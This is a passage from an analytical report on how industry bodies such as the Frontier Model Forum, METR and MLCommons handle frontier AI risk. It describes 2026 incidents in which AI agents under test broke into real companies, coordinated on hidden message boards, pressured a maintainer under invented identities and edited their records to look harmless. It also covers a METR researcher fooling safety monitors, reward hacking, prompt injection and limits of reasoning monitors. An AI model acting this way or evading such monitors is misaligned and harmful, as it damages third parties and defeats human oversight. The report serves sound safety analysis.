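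These counts are crude. A short brief counts as much as a long one, and the FMF's report on its risk taxonomy discusses autonomous behaviour alongside the other two domains. Members can also share what they learn about model autonomy in confidence. The FMF is tiny compared with its members, and the counts cover only what six companies have agreed to publish together, which may be much less than each does alone. For example, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts when it searched for break-ins by its own models in 2026, and a count of FMF briefs includes none of that work.

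### METR's study of four companies

Four FMF members took part in METR's much larger study of loss of control. METR had assessed the risk of catastrophic loss of control from OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes how this assessment led METR to plan similar ones across the industry. METR published the first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study of whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The answer depends on what the agents can do, whether they would try, and whether the company's safeguards would stop them. For the study, the four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and unpublished information about how the companies used them.

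METR measured agents' ability with six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own systems. Agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, as in finding software flaws. They did much worse when a task required strategy, stealth or anticipating an opponent.

To judge whether agents would try, METR collected incidents from companies' public reports, private disclosures and its own tests. It rated each incident by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its permissions and how much it had done to avoid detection. The advocacy group Secure AI Now puts the number of incidents at 44 in its commentary *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. METR found that agents with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish the task, or to appear to have finished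 it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

To test the safeguards, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model would. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. Because the most advanced models need written reasoning to get through hard tasks, METR concluded that these models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did.

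METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the coming months. It relied partly on the companies' own statements about how they trained their models, but it had also seen internal models and monitoring systems that outsiders normally cannot examine.

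### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems. Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then reported similar events. In all the cases described below, agents acted against real people or computers during tests of how well a model could hack.

Anthropic found four incidents, all during capture-the-flag exercises from the same outside partner. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic is most concerned about the incident with Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded malicious software to the public library that most Python programmers install code from. Fifteen systems installed the software, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7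 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target.

Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models regularly described the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. It withdrew that conclusion in September, after its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with edited evidence. Clearer signs of a real target did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify its actions, and recklessness in pursuing a task. It found no coordination between agents, no concealment and no goals beyond the exercise.

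Meta's incident had the same technical cause. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) reports that Irregular, which runs cyber tests for Meta, had misconfigured the test environment, and that the model then exploited a weakness in an outside service. Irregular said this was not a "sandbox escape", in which a model breaks out of a sealed test environment. Google confirmed in September that its models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

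UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge, in ten of which an agent took unsanctioned action on the internet. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to measure what the models could do at their best. Nine of the ten incidents occurred in the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and one in the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts left by earlier agents.

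### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the events back to May, when agents in training, which OpenAI had meant to work separately, began leaving notes for one another in a shared store of software packages. The agents also found ways to reach the internet through the store, although nobody had left a connection open. In early July their activity crashed the store, and the security team rebuilt it without realising that the agents had been using it as a message board. By 8 July the agents had set up another message board.

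The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents looked for solutions on outside services and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a different internal model, from the same family as Astra, found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator login.

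In many cases, agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the answer to their task. They had read online that the test also checked how an agent had reached its answer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Some agents read the message board and declined to take part. One paused because it had concluded that the next step would be unauthorised harm to a real company, but it went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

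OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, nine days after an agent had first shared login details for Hugging Face accounts. An internal team had seen an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July crash did not know how important it was. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes another case from May, in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki, used it as a message board and impersonated its administrator. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public.

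### How far the incidents support the concern

OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" and said that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. None of these cases meets the stricter definitions of loss of control, because people could still stop the agents. AISI, for example, shut down all its runs within an hour of the alert. OpenAI's agents came closest to METR's idea of a rogue deployment, since they cooperated for days without OpenAI's knowledge, although the company had authorised the test runs.

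The cases support only limited conclusions. The evaluators had asked the models to hack something and had switched off safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied that they could solve the challenge only by going beyond it. The agents also had the narrow aim of passing a test.

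Some commentators suspected the reports were a stunt to show off how powerful the models were, according to Out-Law, a law firm's news service. That seems unlikely, because a government institute reported one of the cases, Hugging Face disclosed its own break-in before OpenAI admitted involvement, and OpenAI delayed valuable research as a result.

Techdirt objects to the word "rogue" because it attributes human qualities to software and obscures other important issues. This criticism is fair, but it does little to reduce the risk, because an agent can get past a barrier or mislead a software maintainer without humanlike motives.

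Anthropic found no concealment in its four incidents, but in AISI's tests an agent running the same model edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it. So a model that behaves openly in one setting may not do so in another. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the old transcripts, the monitors that relied on the models' written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to classify the target as simulated.

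The behaviour can also come from ordinary flaws in training. For Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), researchers trained a model on 80 real training environments that were vulnerable to reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It did not go as far before this training. Removing every flaw is hard. During a month-long freeze that spring, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the training environments it was using.

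The incidents make misalignment and slow detection much harder to dismiss. They are weaker evidence that people could lose control permanently, because no agent withstood a determined effort to shut it down. METR had reached a similar conclusion in May, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Delays and a missing response

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold. Parekh (2026), citing Axios in the newsletter *AI*, reported that OpenAI had paused training on its most capable models for a second time by late September, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour.

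OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had cancelled the model's October release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. This is a rare case of a company withholding a model because of how it tended to behave rather than what it could help someone do. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

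Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would start training its next model in January, at least six weeks late, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Concern about misuse therefore delayed releases, and concern about alignment was one reason for delaying training. The training delay may not achieve much by itself. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

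The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) seems to have made no public statement about the incidents. Its first major release after them was the November framework for rating jailbreaks, and the announcement did not mention the incidents. The framework would not have applied to these cases, since the evaluators had already switched off many of the safeguards that a jailbreak would have to get past. The FMF listed its next steps as stronger safeguards, better tests of cyber capabilities and shared ways to prepare for AI-enabled cyber threats. Members may have discussed the incidents under their confidential sharing agreement, but Anthropic says it began its own search for break-ins because of OpenAI's disclosure.

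### Reasons to put misuse first

Misuse has clearer precedents. People have attacked each other with chemical weapons and computer viruses for decades, and criminals now use AI agents. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a suspected criminal who built a system of agents from a coding chatbot and a set of instructions. The system compromised thousands of login details in under six hours and solved some of its technical problems without human help. These clearer precedents were a strong reason to start with misuse in 2025, when the FMF wrote that autonomous behaviour had no historical precedents. That reason is weaker now, because the break-ins of 2026 are precedents for autonomous behaviour. Neither the break-ins nor the theft of login details came near a catastrophe, so they are evidence of how a disaster might start rather than how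 large it would be.

A second argument is that misuse has more experts. A company that wants to know whether its model could help make a pathogen can ask virologists, and governments have run biosecurity and cyber defence programmes for years. Loss of control has no comparable profession. However, an industry body is unusually well placed to study it, because its members own the models, the training records and the transcripts. Nobody outside OpenAI, for example, could have reconstructed the message board from its agents' own reasoning. The shortage of outside experts is therefore also a reason for the FMF to do more on loss of control.

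Governments have also shown more interest in misuse, and the FMF wants governments to use its work. Meserole told the House subcommittee on cybersecurity that the FMF addressed large-scale risks, "including and especially" those from advanced cyber capabilities. In August, the White House invited AI companies to discuss a voluntary scheme for testing models' cyber abilities. But governments get much of their information about AI risk from the companies, so their priorities may partly reflect what the industry has told them. Those priorities can also change. After the Hugging Face break-in, a group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, and AISI concluded that harm could come from agents exceeding their authority in a research setting as well as from deliberate misuse.

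The best argument for putting misuse first is that companies can test for it, for example with uplift studies and cyber ranges. Anthropic argues that a common scale for jailbreaks would let developers and governments discuss their severity in consistent terms. Tests for loss of control are less settled, though researchers have made progress. Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation and found that the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The comparison is useful, but Anthropic doubts how well it predicts behaviour outside a simulation, and its tests before release had not revealed the problem. A body that waits for reliable tests before addressing loss of control might therefore act only after a serious incident. METR's study suggests a practical alternative, collecting real incidents and rating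 them on a common scale.

### Objections to putting misuse first

One objection to the idea of misuse is that it places the fault with users. A company that sees malicious customers as the main danger will concentrate on customers' requests and how to refuse them, and may neglect what its own agents do before there are any customers. There is some evidence of this at OpenAI, which had not extended the safeguards on its public products to the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. It also had a system for monitoring written reasoning that would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, but was not running it on those tests. Anthropic also admits that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

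A defender of the misuse approach could reply that it does not excuse developers. Misuse thresholds require a company to add safeguards or hold back a model, regardless of how much blame the attacker bears. Some of the same measures also help against misalignment. Anthropic estimated that the filters that stop Claude Fable 5 customers from launching cyberattacks would have blocked its three main incidents. This suggests that the problem was partly where companies applied their safeguards rather than which danger they designed them for. Secure AI Now similarly argues that lawmakers focus on testing public products and so miss the most significant risks. A company could keep misuse as its priority and still answer this objection by protecting its internal tests as carefully as its products.

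The other objection is that the FMF's priorities lag behind the evidence. METR warned about agents inside AI companies in May, and the disclosures began in July, but by November the FMF's main new publication was about jailbreaks. In the FMF's defence, six competitors need time to agree, and guidance written a few weeks after an incident could be wrong. Anthropic's own account changed between July and September. Misuse was also becoming more urgent in that period, as models got better at hacking. The FMF says every member's framework names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, whereas the members disagree about how to cover autonomous behaviour.

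That defence works better for the definition of loss of control than for the practical lessons of the incidents. Anthropic and AISI separately decided to restrict internet access during tests, check beforehand that a task has a legitimate solution and monitor agents while they work. Irregular said in August that it was writing its own guidance. Four of the FMF's six members have now had an agent break into an outside company's systems, so they have the experience and a shared interest in avoiding another case. They could write a joint brief on how to test hacking agents safely without settling what loss of control means, and it would probably add more than a sixth brief on biology.

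## The mitigations the bodies adopt

When a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer needs mitigations before release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) groups the measures that the Forum's members use or study into five classes. Some change the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves, and others change the system around the model. The report does not cover a company's general security or its internal decision-making.

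| Class | What it acts on | Use against misuse | Use against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting capability | Training data or weights | Yes | Yes in principle, but mostly untried |
| Shaping behaviour | How the model answers and makes decisions | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and intervening | Requests, answers, written reasoning and activity inside the model | Yes | Yes |
| Controlling access | Who can use the model, and what the model can reach | Yes, mainly through checks on users | Yes, mainly through limits on the model |
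| Supporting outside defences | Laboratories, software makers, governments and others | Yes | A little, through research |

None of the five deals directly with automated AI research by obedient agents, although this is part of the FMF's domain of advanced autonomous behaviour. The company itself orders that research, so the model has no harmful request to refuse. Limiting how long agents can work alone would slow the research, but the FMF suggests such limits to contain a model that misbehaves.

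### Limiting what a model can do

The most direct approach is data filtering, in which a developer removes material such as weapons instructions from the training data to keep the model from learning it. A model without that knowledge cannot pass it on to an attacker or use it for its own aims.

Much of this knowledge also has good uses. If a developer removed everything about attacks on pump controls, the model would be less able to help a water company defend those controls. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that a model may work out dangerous information from harmless pieces, and that a user can supply what is missing.

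Unlearning removes an ability after training, but people can often restore it with modest effort. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) includes a proposal called false learning, in which a developer teaches a model plausible but wrong instructions for dangerous procedures. This could mislead an honest researcher as well as an attacker. In February 2026 the Forum still described unlearning and false learning as largely experimental for cyber risks.

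### Shaping how it behaves

Developers can instead leave the knowledge in place and train the model not to use it harmfully. They show it examples of good answers, reward the answers that people prefer, or have another AI system grade answers against written principles. The same methods can teach a model to refuse a gang's request and to stay within its permissions when it works alone. Refusal training and automated monitoring of requests and answers were the only two kinds of technical safeguard that the Frontier Model Forum found in every member's framework in July 2025.

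This training changes how a model behaves but leaves its underlying abilities intact, so a jailbreak or a small amount of further training can bring harmful behaviour back. If the developer overcorrects, the model refuses legitimate requests, such as medical questions.

Misalignment is harder to detect. A model might learn a different aim from the one its developer intended and still do well in training because both aims earn the same reward. It might even behave well to avoid being changed further. A developer can test refusals by making harmful requests, but an unintended aim may not show until the model is in a new situation. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that the field has no reliable way to measure how well alignment training has worked.

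### Detecting and intervening

Most developers also monitor the model while people use it. A classifier is an AI system that sorts requests or answers into categories such as harmful and harmless. A linear probe is a simpler detector that uses less computation and picks up telltale patterns in the model's internal activity. It could in principle detect deception even when the answer looks innocent, but developers usually have to retrain it for each new model. When a detector flags a problem, the system can block the answer, end the session or pass the case to a human reviewer.

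The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges a trade-off between catching more harm and blocking more innocent users. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 95 of them but blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It would block about 10,000 harmless requests, so less than 1% of the requests it blocks would be harmful.

Anthropic makes this trade-off explicit in its cyber classifiers for Claude Fable 5. It divides requests into prohibited uses, benign uses, and uses that could serve attackers or defenders, which it splits into high-risk and low-risk. The classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk uses, such as authorised attempts to break into a client's network. Anthropic is blocking these authorised attempts until it has better ways to identify legitimate security professionals. The classifiers also block a "safety margin" of requests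 that are probably harmless, and Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

Blocking a request also lets an attacker know they have been detected. The Frontier Model Forum points out that outright refusals may encourage attackers to change their approach and become harder to spot. A developer could instead let the conversation continue and monitor it, but then has to be confident that the model won't reveal anything useful.

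### Monitoring written reasoning

Detection is most useful against misalignment when it covers the model's written reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) explains that standard AI models cannot carry out long sequences of reasoning without writing them down, so a harmful plan with many steps will probably leave traces in the text. But the text may not reflect what the model is computing, and a harmful act that takes little thought may not show up in it.

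The FMF recommends four norms for developers:

- publish tests of how well people can monitor their models' reasoning;
- avoid training the reasoning to "look nice";
- prefer model designs that need written reasoning for long problems;
- count any loss of monitorability as a cost when they choose how to build a model.

The second norm matters because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to hide its intentions rather than change them. The FMF does not recommend that companies publish the raw reasoning, because public criticism could tempt them to tidy it up, which would create the same risk.

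Other considerations can outweigh several of the brief's recommendations. The FMF does not set a minimum level of monitorability, so a company that judged the benefits large enough could follow the brief and still produce a model whose reasoning nobody can read.

Some evidence suggests that this monitoring works. OpenAI found that monitors that saw only a model's actions and final answers did far worse than monitors that read its reasoning. Most of the leading reasoning models it tested were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly so. In another study, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their written reasoning, which suggests that they might also struggle to disguise it. However, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025), which the FMF cites, warns that this monitoring lets some misbehaviour go unnoticed. In 2026, for example, monitors that relied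 on Claude Mythos 5's reasoning accepted its mistaken belief that a real target was simulated.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all members of the FMF, have only partly adopted the first norm. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators for developers to publish, covering the quality of the reasoning and how well monitors work. An audit found that none of the three companies had disclosed all four.

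### Controlling access

Controls on who can use a model mostly defend against misuse. A developer can check customers' identities, limit a less restricted version to vetted researchers, or release a model in stages. The Frontier Model Forum notes that strict vetting may shut out small organisations, which could be the ones that most need help with their defences. Vetting can also fail, because people can forge credentials or change employers.

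Controls on the model itself are more useful against misalignment. One is a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files, networks and tools the model can reach. The developer can also require a person's approval before the model runs code or opens a database. If the agent at the water company breaks its rules, these limits can still prevent it from reaching the pumps.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) applies this idea to agents that people use for ordinary work. It focuses mainly on attackers who take over somebody else's agent. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. An engineer's agent might open a stranger's email, mistake the hidden instructions for the engineer's, and send the stranger the company's passwords.

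The FMF includes such cases under "misaligned agent actions", along with actions that result from an agent's own accumulated errors. This uses "misaligned" more broadly than usual. The agent has done something its developer did not intend, but a person has deliberately used it to cause harm, so the attack also fits the definition of misuse.

An agent is especially exposed to attack if it can see private data, read untrusted material and send messages to outsiders. Security specialists call this combination the "lethal trifecta". One proposed rule is never to give an agent all three abilities. An email attack meant to steal passwords fails if the agent cannot read strangers' emails, cannot see the passwords or can write only to approved addresses. Each restriction makes the agent less useful.

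Such restrictions are deterministic, meaning they apply the same rule every time, however convincing the hidden instructions are. A classifier is probabilistic and will sometimes be wrong, so the FMF advises against relying on detection alone. Deterministic controls still have to be set up correctly. In the incidents at Anthropic and Meta in 2026, agents reached real companies because people had misconfigured the tests.

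The Frontier Model Forum also recommends that people approve an agent's high-stakes or irreversible actions. Reviewing these actions gets harder as the number of agents grows. If 200 agents each ask for approval five times an hour, a single supervisor has less than four seconds for each decision. The FMF warns that people who approve such requests without reviewing them create only an "illusion of oversight". Agents could instead carry out routine steps on their own and ask a person only about important or uncertain ones, but then somebody has to decide correctly which steps are routine.

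### Supporting outside defences

The last class of mitigations helps people outside the company defend themselves. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus, and an AI developer can help them improve those checks. Health authorities can look for signs of an outbreak in wastewater. In cybersecurity, some developers give vetted defenders early or fuller access to their models to help them find and fix flaws before attackers do.

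These defences work even if the attacker uses another company's model. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) considers this especially important because dangerous abilities become cheaper over time, and one developer's safeguards don't stop an attacker from using a rival model that has none. But an AI developer cannot make a DNA company check its orders, and in July 2025 the FMF noted that the law did not require these checks.

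Almost all the FMF's examples in this class are about misuse. For misalignment, it mentions supporting research on tools to detect unexpected behaviour or a gradual change in a model's goals.

### Layers that fail together

Since every class has gaps, the FMF recommends combining several. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail independently. Suppose that a model's refusal training, a classifier on requests and a monitor on answers each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, all three miss

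10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1%

or one request in a thousand.

Now suppose that the layers share a weakness that defeats all three 2% of the time, and that they fail independently the other 98% of the time. Together they miss

2% + (98% × 0.1%) ≈ 2.1%

which is about 21 times as many. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would barely help, since the total would still be about 2.0%. A fourth layer that also missed 10% of requests but did not share the weakness would cut the total to about 0.2%.

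The Frontier Model Forum asks for layers of safeguards with "uncorrelated failure modes", but these may be hard to build. For example, a developer can use a second copy of a model as the classifier that monitors the first, and the copy may well miss the same things. A monitor that relies on a model's account of its own actions has a similar problem. Limits on network access or checks on DNA orders are more likely to fail for different reasons than the model does.

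Even independent layers can fail against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the attacker loses access after ten attempts, the chance is only about 1%. Detecting repeated attempts can therefore matter as much as adding another layer.

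### Testing and residual risk

Developers test safeguards separately to find which are weak, and together to find problems that appear only in combination. Their own staff know the system well but may share its designers' assumptions, so some companies also bring in outside specialists or pay members of the public who report flaws. In another exercise, one team tries to defeat the safeguards while a second team tries to detect its attempts.

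Many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect a real attacker to have. If the safeguards hold under those conditions, they should also hold against weaker attackers. The Frontier Model Forum still recommends monitoring after release, because attackers learn and safeguards that once worked may stop working.

When a safeguard fails, the developer has to judge how serious the failure is. In November 2026, the FMF proposed a framework for rating jailbreaks that uses the same four factors as a draft scale from Anthropic. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compared the FMF's framework to CVSS, a common scale for rating software flaws. Anthropic's draft has five levels, from 0 to 4, each several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise a calculated score if they think it understates the danger, but cannot lower it.

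Anthropic's scale compares a jailbroken model with the tools attackers have at the time, so its baseline changes. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have scored highly then if no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

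To turn test results into residual risk, a developer also needs to estimate how many people will attack and how capable they are. Suppose that 50 gangs a year try to use a model against water companies, that 2% of them get past the safeguards, and that the model's help raises a gang's chance of success by ten percentage points. The model then adds

50 × 2% × 10% = 0.1

successful attacks a year, or one every ten years. Without safeguards, it would add five a year. If the testers were too optimistic and 20% of gangs get through, the model adds one a year.

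Developers can vary each number in this way to see which matters most. Tests can provide the safeguard figure, but experts have to estimate the number of gangs. The Frontier Model Forum says some developers have begun to explore this kind of modelling.

Some developers also write down their whole argument, including the evidence and assumptions it depends on. For Claude 4, Anthropic published its safeguards, its reasons for considering the remaining risk low enough, and the conditions it had to maintain for that judgement to stay valid. Outsiders can then challenge a particular step. But the FMF does not say how much remaining risk is acceptable. It says this depends on how the company releases the model and on the wider risks at the time, so two companies could get identical test results and make opposite decisions.

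### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so its developer loses most of the controls described above. The developer cannot see requests, block answers or close an attacker's account. People who build products with the model can add their own classifiers, but an attacker will leave them out.

When a model can be downloaded, the only safeguards that come with it are those the developer has built into the weights. The Frontier Model Forum says that refusal training may be less robust in these models, since anyone who has the weights can train the model further. Filtering the training data may last longer, but users can still add the missing knowledge. The developer therefore has to rely more on testing before release and on defences outside the model. Test results from a company's own website, where several layers protect the model,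 are weak evidence of how safe the same model is when downloaded.

The Frontier Model Forum accepts that open-weight developers may need different practices, but it had not settled on any by June 2025 and listed the subject as ongoing work.

### How well deployed safeguards work

Companies publish much more about which safeguards they use than about how often they fail. Anthropic's account of Fable 5 lists in detail what its cyber classifiers should block, but gives no figure for how much they miss. The best results come from tests of single safeguards, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which the company trains from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. According to the Frontier Model Forum, these classifiers withstood thousands of hours of attempts by human testers to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different requests. This is encouraging, but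 it covers only the methods those testers tried.

There is also evidence that safeguards can reduce misaligned behaviour. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI found a more than hundredfold drop in attacks on infrastructure, though this figure compares test conditions and is not a failure rate among real users.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Cost is a useful measure because almost any safeguard will fail if someone puts in enough effort. Using the same test for every model also lets outsiders compare companies, which they cannot do when each company designs its own. But the cheapest model to defeat matters most, since an attacker can choose it.

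Outsiders who find a weakness may have trouble reporting it. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Companies listen, but dispute how serious a finding is and do not promise to fix it. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, and so has unusually good access to these companies.

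### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a March 2025 agreement that lets members privately tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern.

Competitors that exchange information risk breaking competition law or revealing trade secrets. The Frontier Model Forum therefore set up legal and technical protections and limited how recipients may use the information. If one company shares a jailbreak, another may use it to test its own safeguards or train its model to resist the attack, but not for purposes unrelated to safety and security.

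In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The FMF had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biological and cyber questions that could serve good or harmful purposes. Nearly all these examples are about misuse. The FMF did not say how many items members had shared or give an example of a company fixing something as a result, so outsiders cannot judge how much the agreement has achieved.

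In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum distinguished between sharing information, reporting an incident to a regulator, and responding to the incident. It argued that a system designed for one of these often works badly for another.

| Activity | When it happens | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Continuously, and usually by choice | Developers, researchers and governments, in any direction | The developer tells its rivals which jailbreak the gang used |
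| Incident reporting | After an event that meets set criteria, usually because a law requires it | The developer informs an authority | The developer notifies the state, if the harm is severe enough |
| Incident response | As soon as someone identifies the incident | The developer's own teams, with outside help if needed | Staff cut off the gang's access and help to restore the water supply |

The FMF warns that companies will share less information if sharing it can trigger a duty to report. It also wants reporting deadlines that leave time for proper analysis, and points out that a duty to report does not give anyone the ability to respond. These concerns are reasonable, but they also suit companies that would prefer fewer and later reports. A regulator could address the concern about deadlines by asking for a short early notice and a full analysis later.

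Under the present agreement, lessons from one member's near-miss can stay among the six member companies. The FMF told a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, that it had no part in mandatory reporting, according to its Frontier Model Forum slides. It plans to include other frontier developers and explore sharing with governments, but in May 2026 it still described both as future work. Until that happens, a developer outside the FMF may have to discover for itself a weakness that all six members already know about.

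## How other industry bodies define AI risk

Industry bodies mean different things by "safety" and "risk". The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) concentrates on catastrophic harm. Other bodies write mainly for companies that buy AI systems or build products with them, whose worries are more ordinary, such as a chatbot that defames a customer, a thief who copies a model or an agent that books the wrong flight.

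### MLCommons and the content of answers

MLCommons publishes AILuminate, a benchmark that tests how chatbots respond to requests for dangerous, illegal or otherwise unwanted material. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version, which has 12 hazard categories.

| Group | Hazard categories |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons |
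| Non-physical | Non-violent crimes; intellectual property; defamation; hate; privacy |
| Contextual | Sexual content; specialised advice on elections, finance, health or law |

Contextual hazards are harmful only in some products, so a company can leave them out of its assessment if they don't apply.

The list overlaps with the FMF's on CBRN weapons and hacking. It puts CBRN weapons under indiscriminate weapons, along with powerful explosives, and hacking under non-violent crimes, along with theft and drug offences. Each category has 1,000 of the 12,000 official test prompts, so the test gives indiscriminate weapons the same weight as defamation.

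In most categories, a chatbot may describe a harmful act but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. For example, it can explain what nerve gas does, but not how to make it. It may repeat common knowledge, but its answer fails if it combines scattered facts into a plan of action. The rules are looser for fiction, where a character may urge an accomplice to rob a bank, though the chatbot may not urge its user to do so.

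For specialised advice, the judges instead check whether the answer has a disclaimer and ignore whether the advice is right. A chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine can pass if it also tells the user to see a doctor, while one that gives the right dose without a warning fails. Judging is much easier this way because nobody has to check the advice itself, but readers can learn little from the benchmark about what happens to people who follow it. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their categories to assess the risk of actual harm.

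### From answers to a grade

MLCommons sends the chatbot each prompt and judges its single reply. Half the prompts imitate a naive user who asks outright for something harmful. The other half imitate a user who knows a few simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret so that developers cannot train their models to pass.

Several AI models then label each answer as a violation or not. MLCommons trained some of these models on answers that three people had each labelled, using the majority label. It also keeps secret which models it uses and how it combines their labels, because a developer could otherwise filter its product's answers with the same models and get a perfect score without having a perfectly safe product.

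The chatbot's score is the percentage of its answers that are violations. To turn this into a grade, MLCommons divides it by a reference score. To get the reference score, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models that have fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and uses the worse of their scores. Models of this size are small by current standards, so a "Good" grade means that a chatbot is roughly as safe as the best small models that anyone can download.

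Suppose the reference system's score is 3%, an invented figure, and a new chatbot gives 240 violating answers. Its score is

240 ÷ 12,000 = 2%

and its ratio to the reference is

2% ÷ 3% ≈ 0.67

which earns it a "Good".

| Grade | Rule | Violations in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of answers | 12 or fewer |
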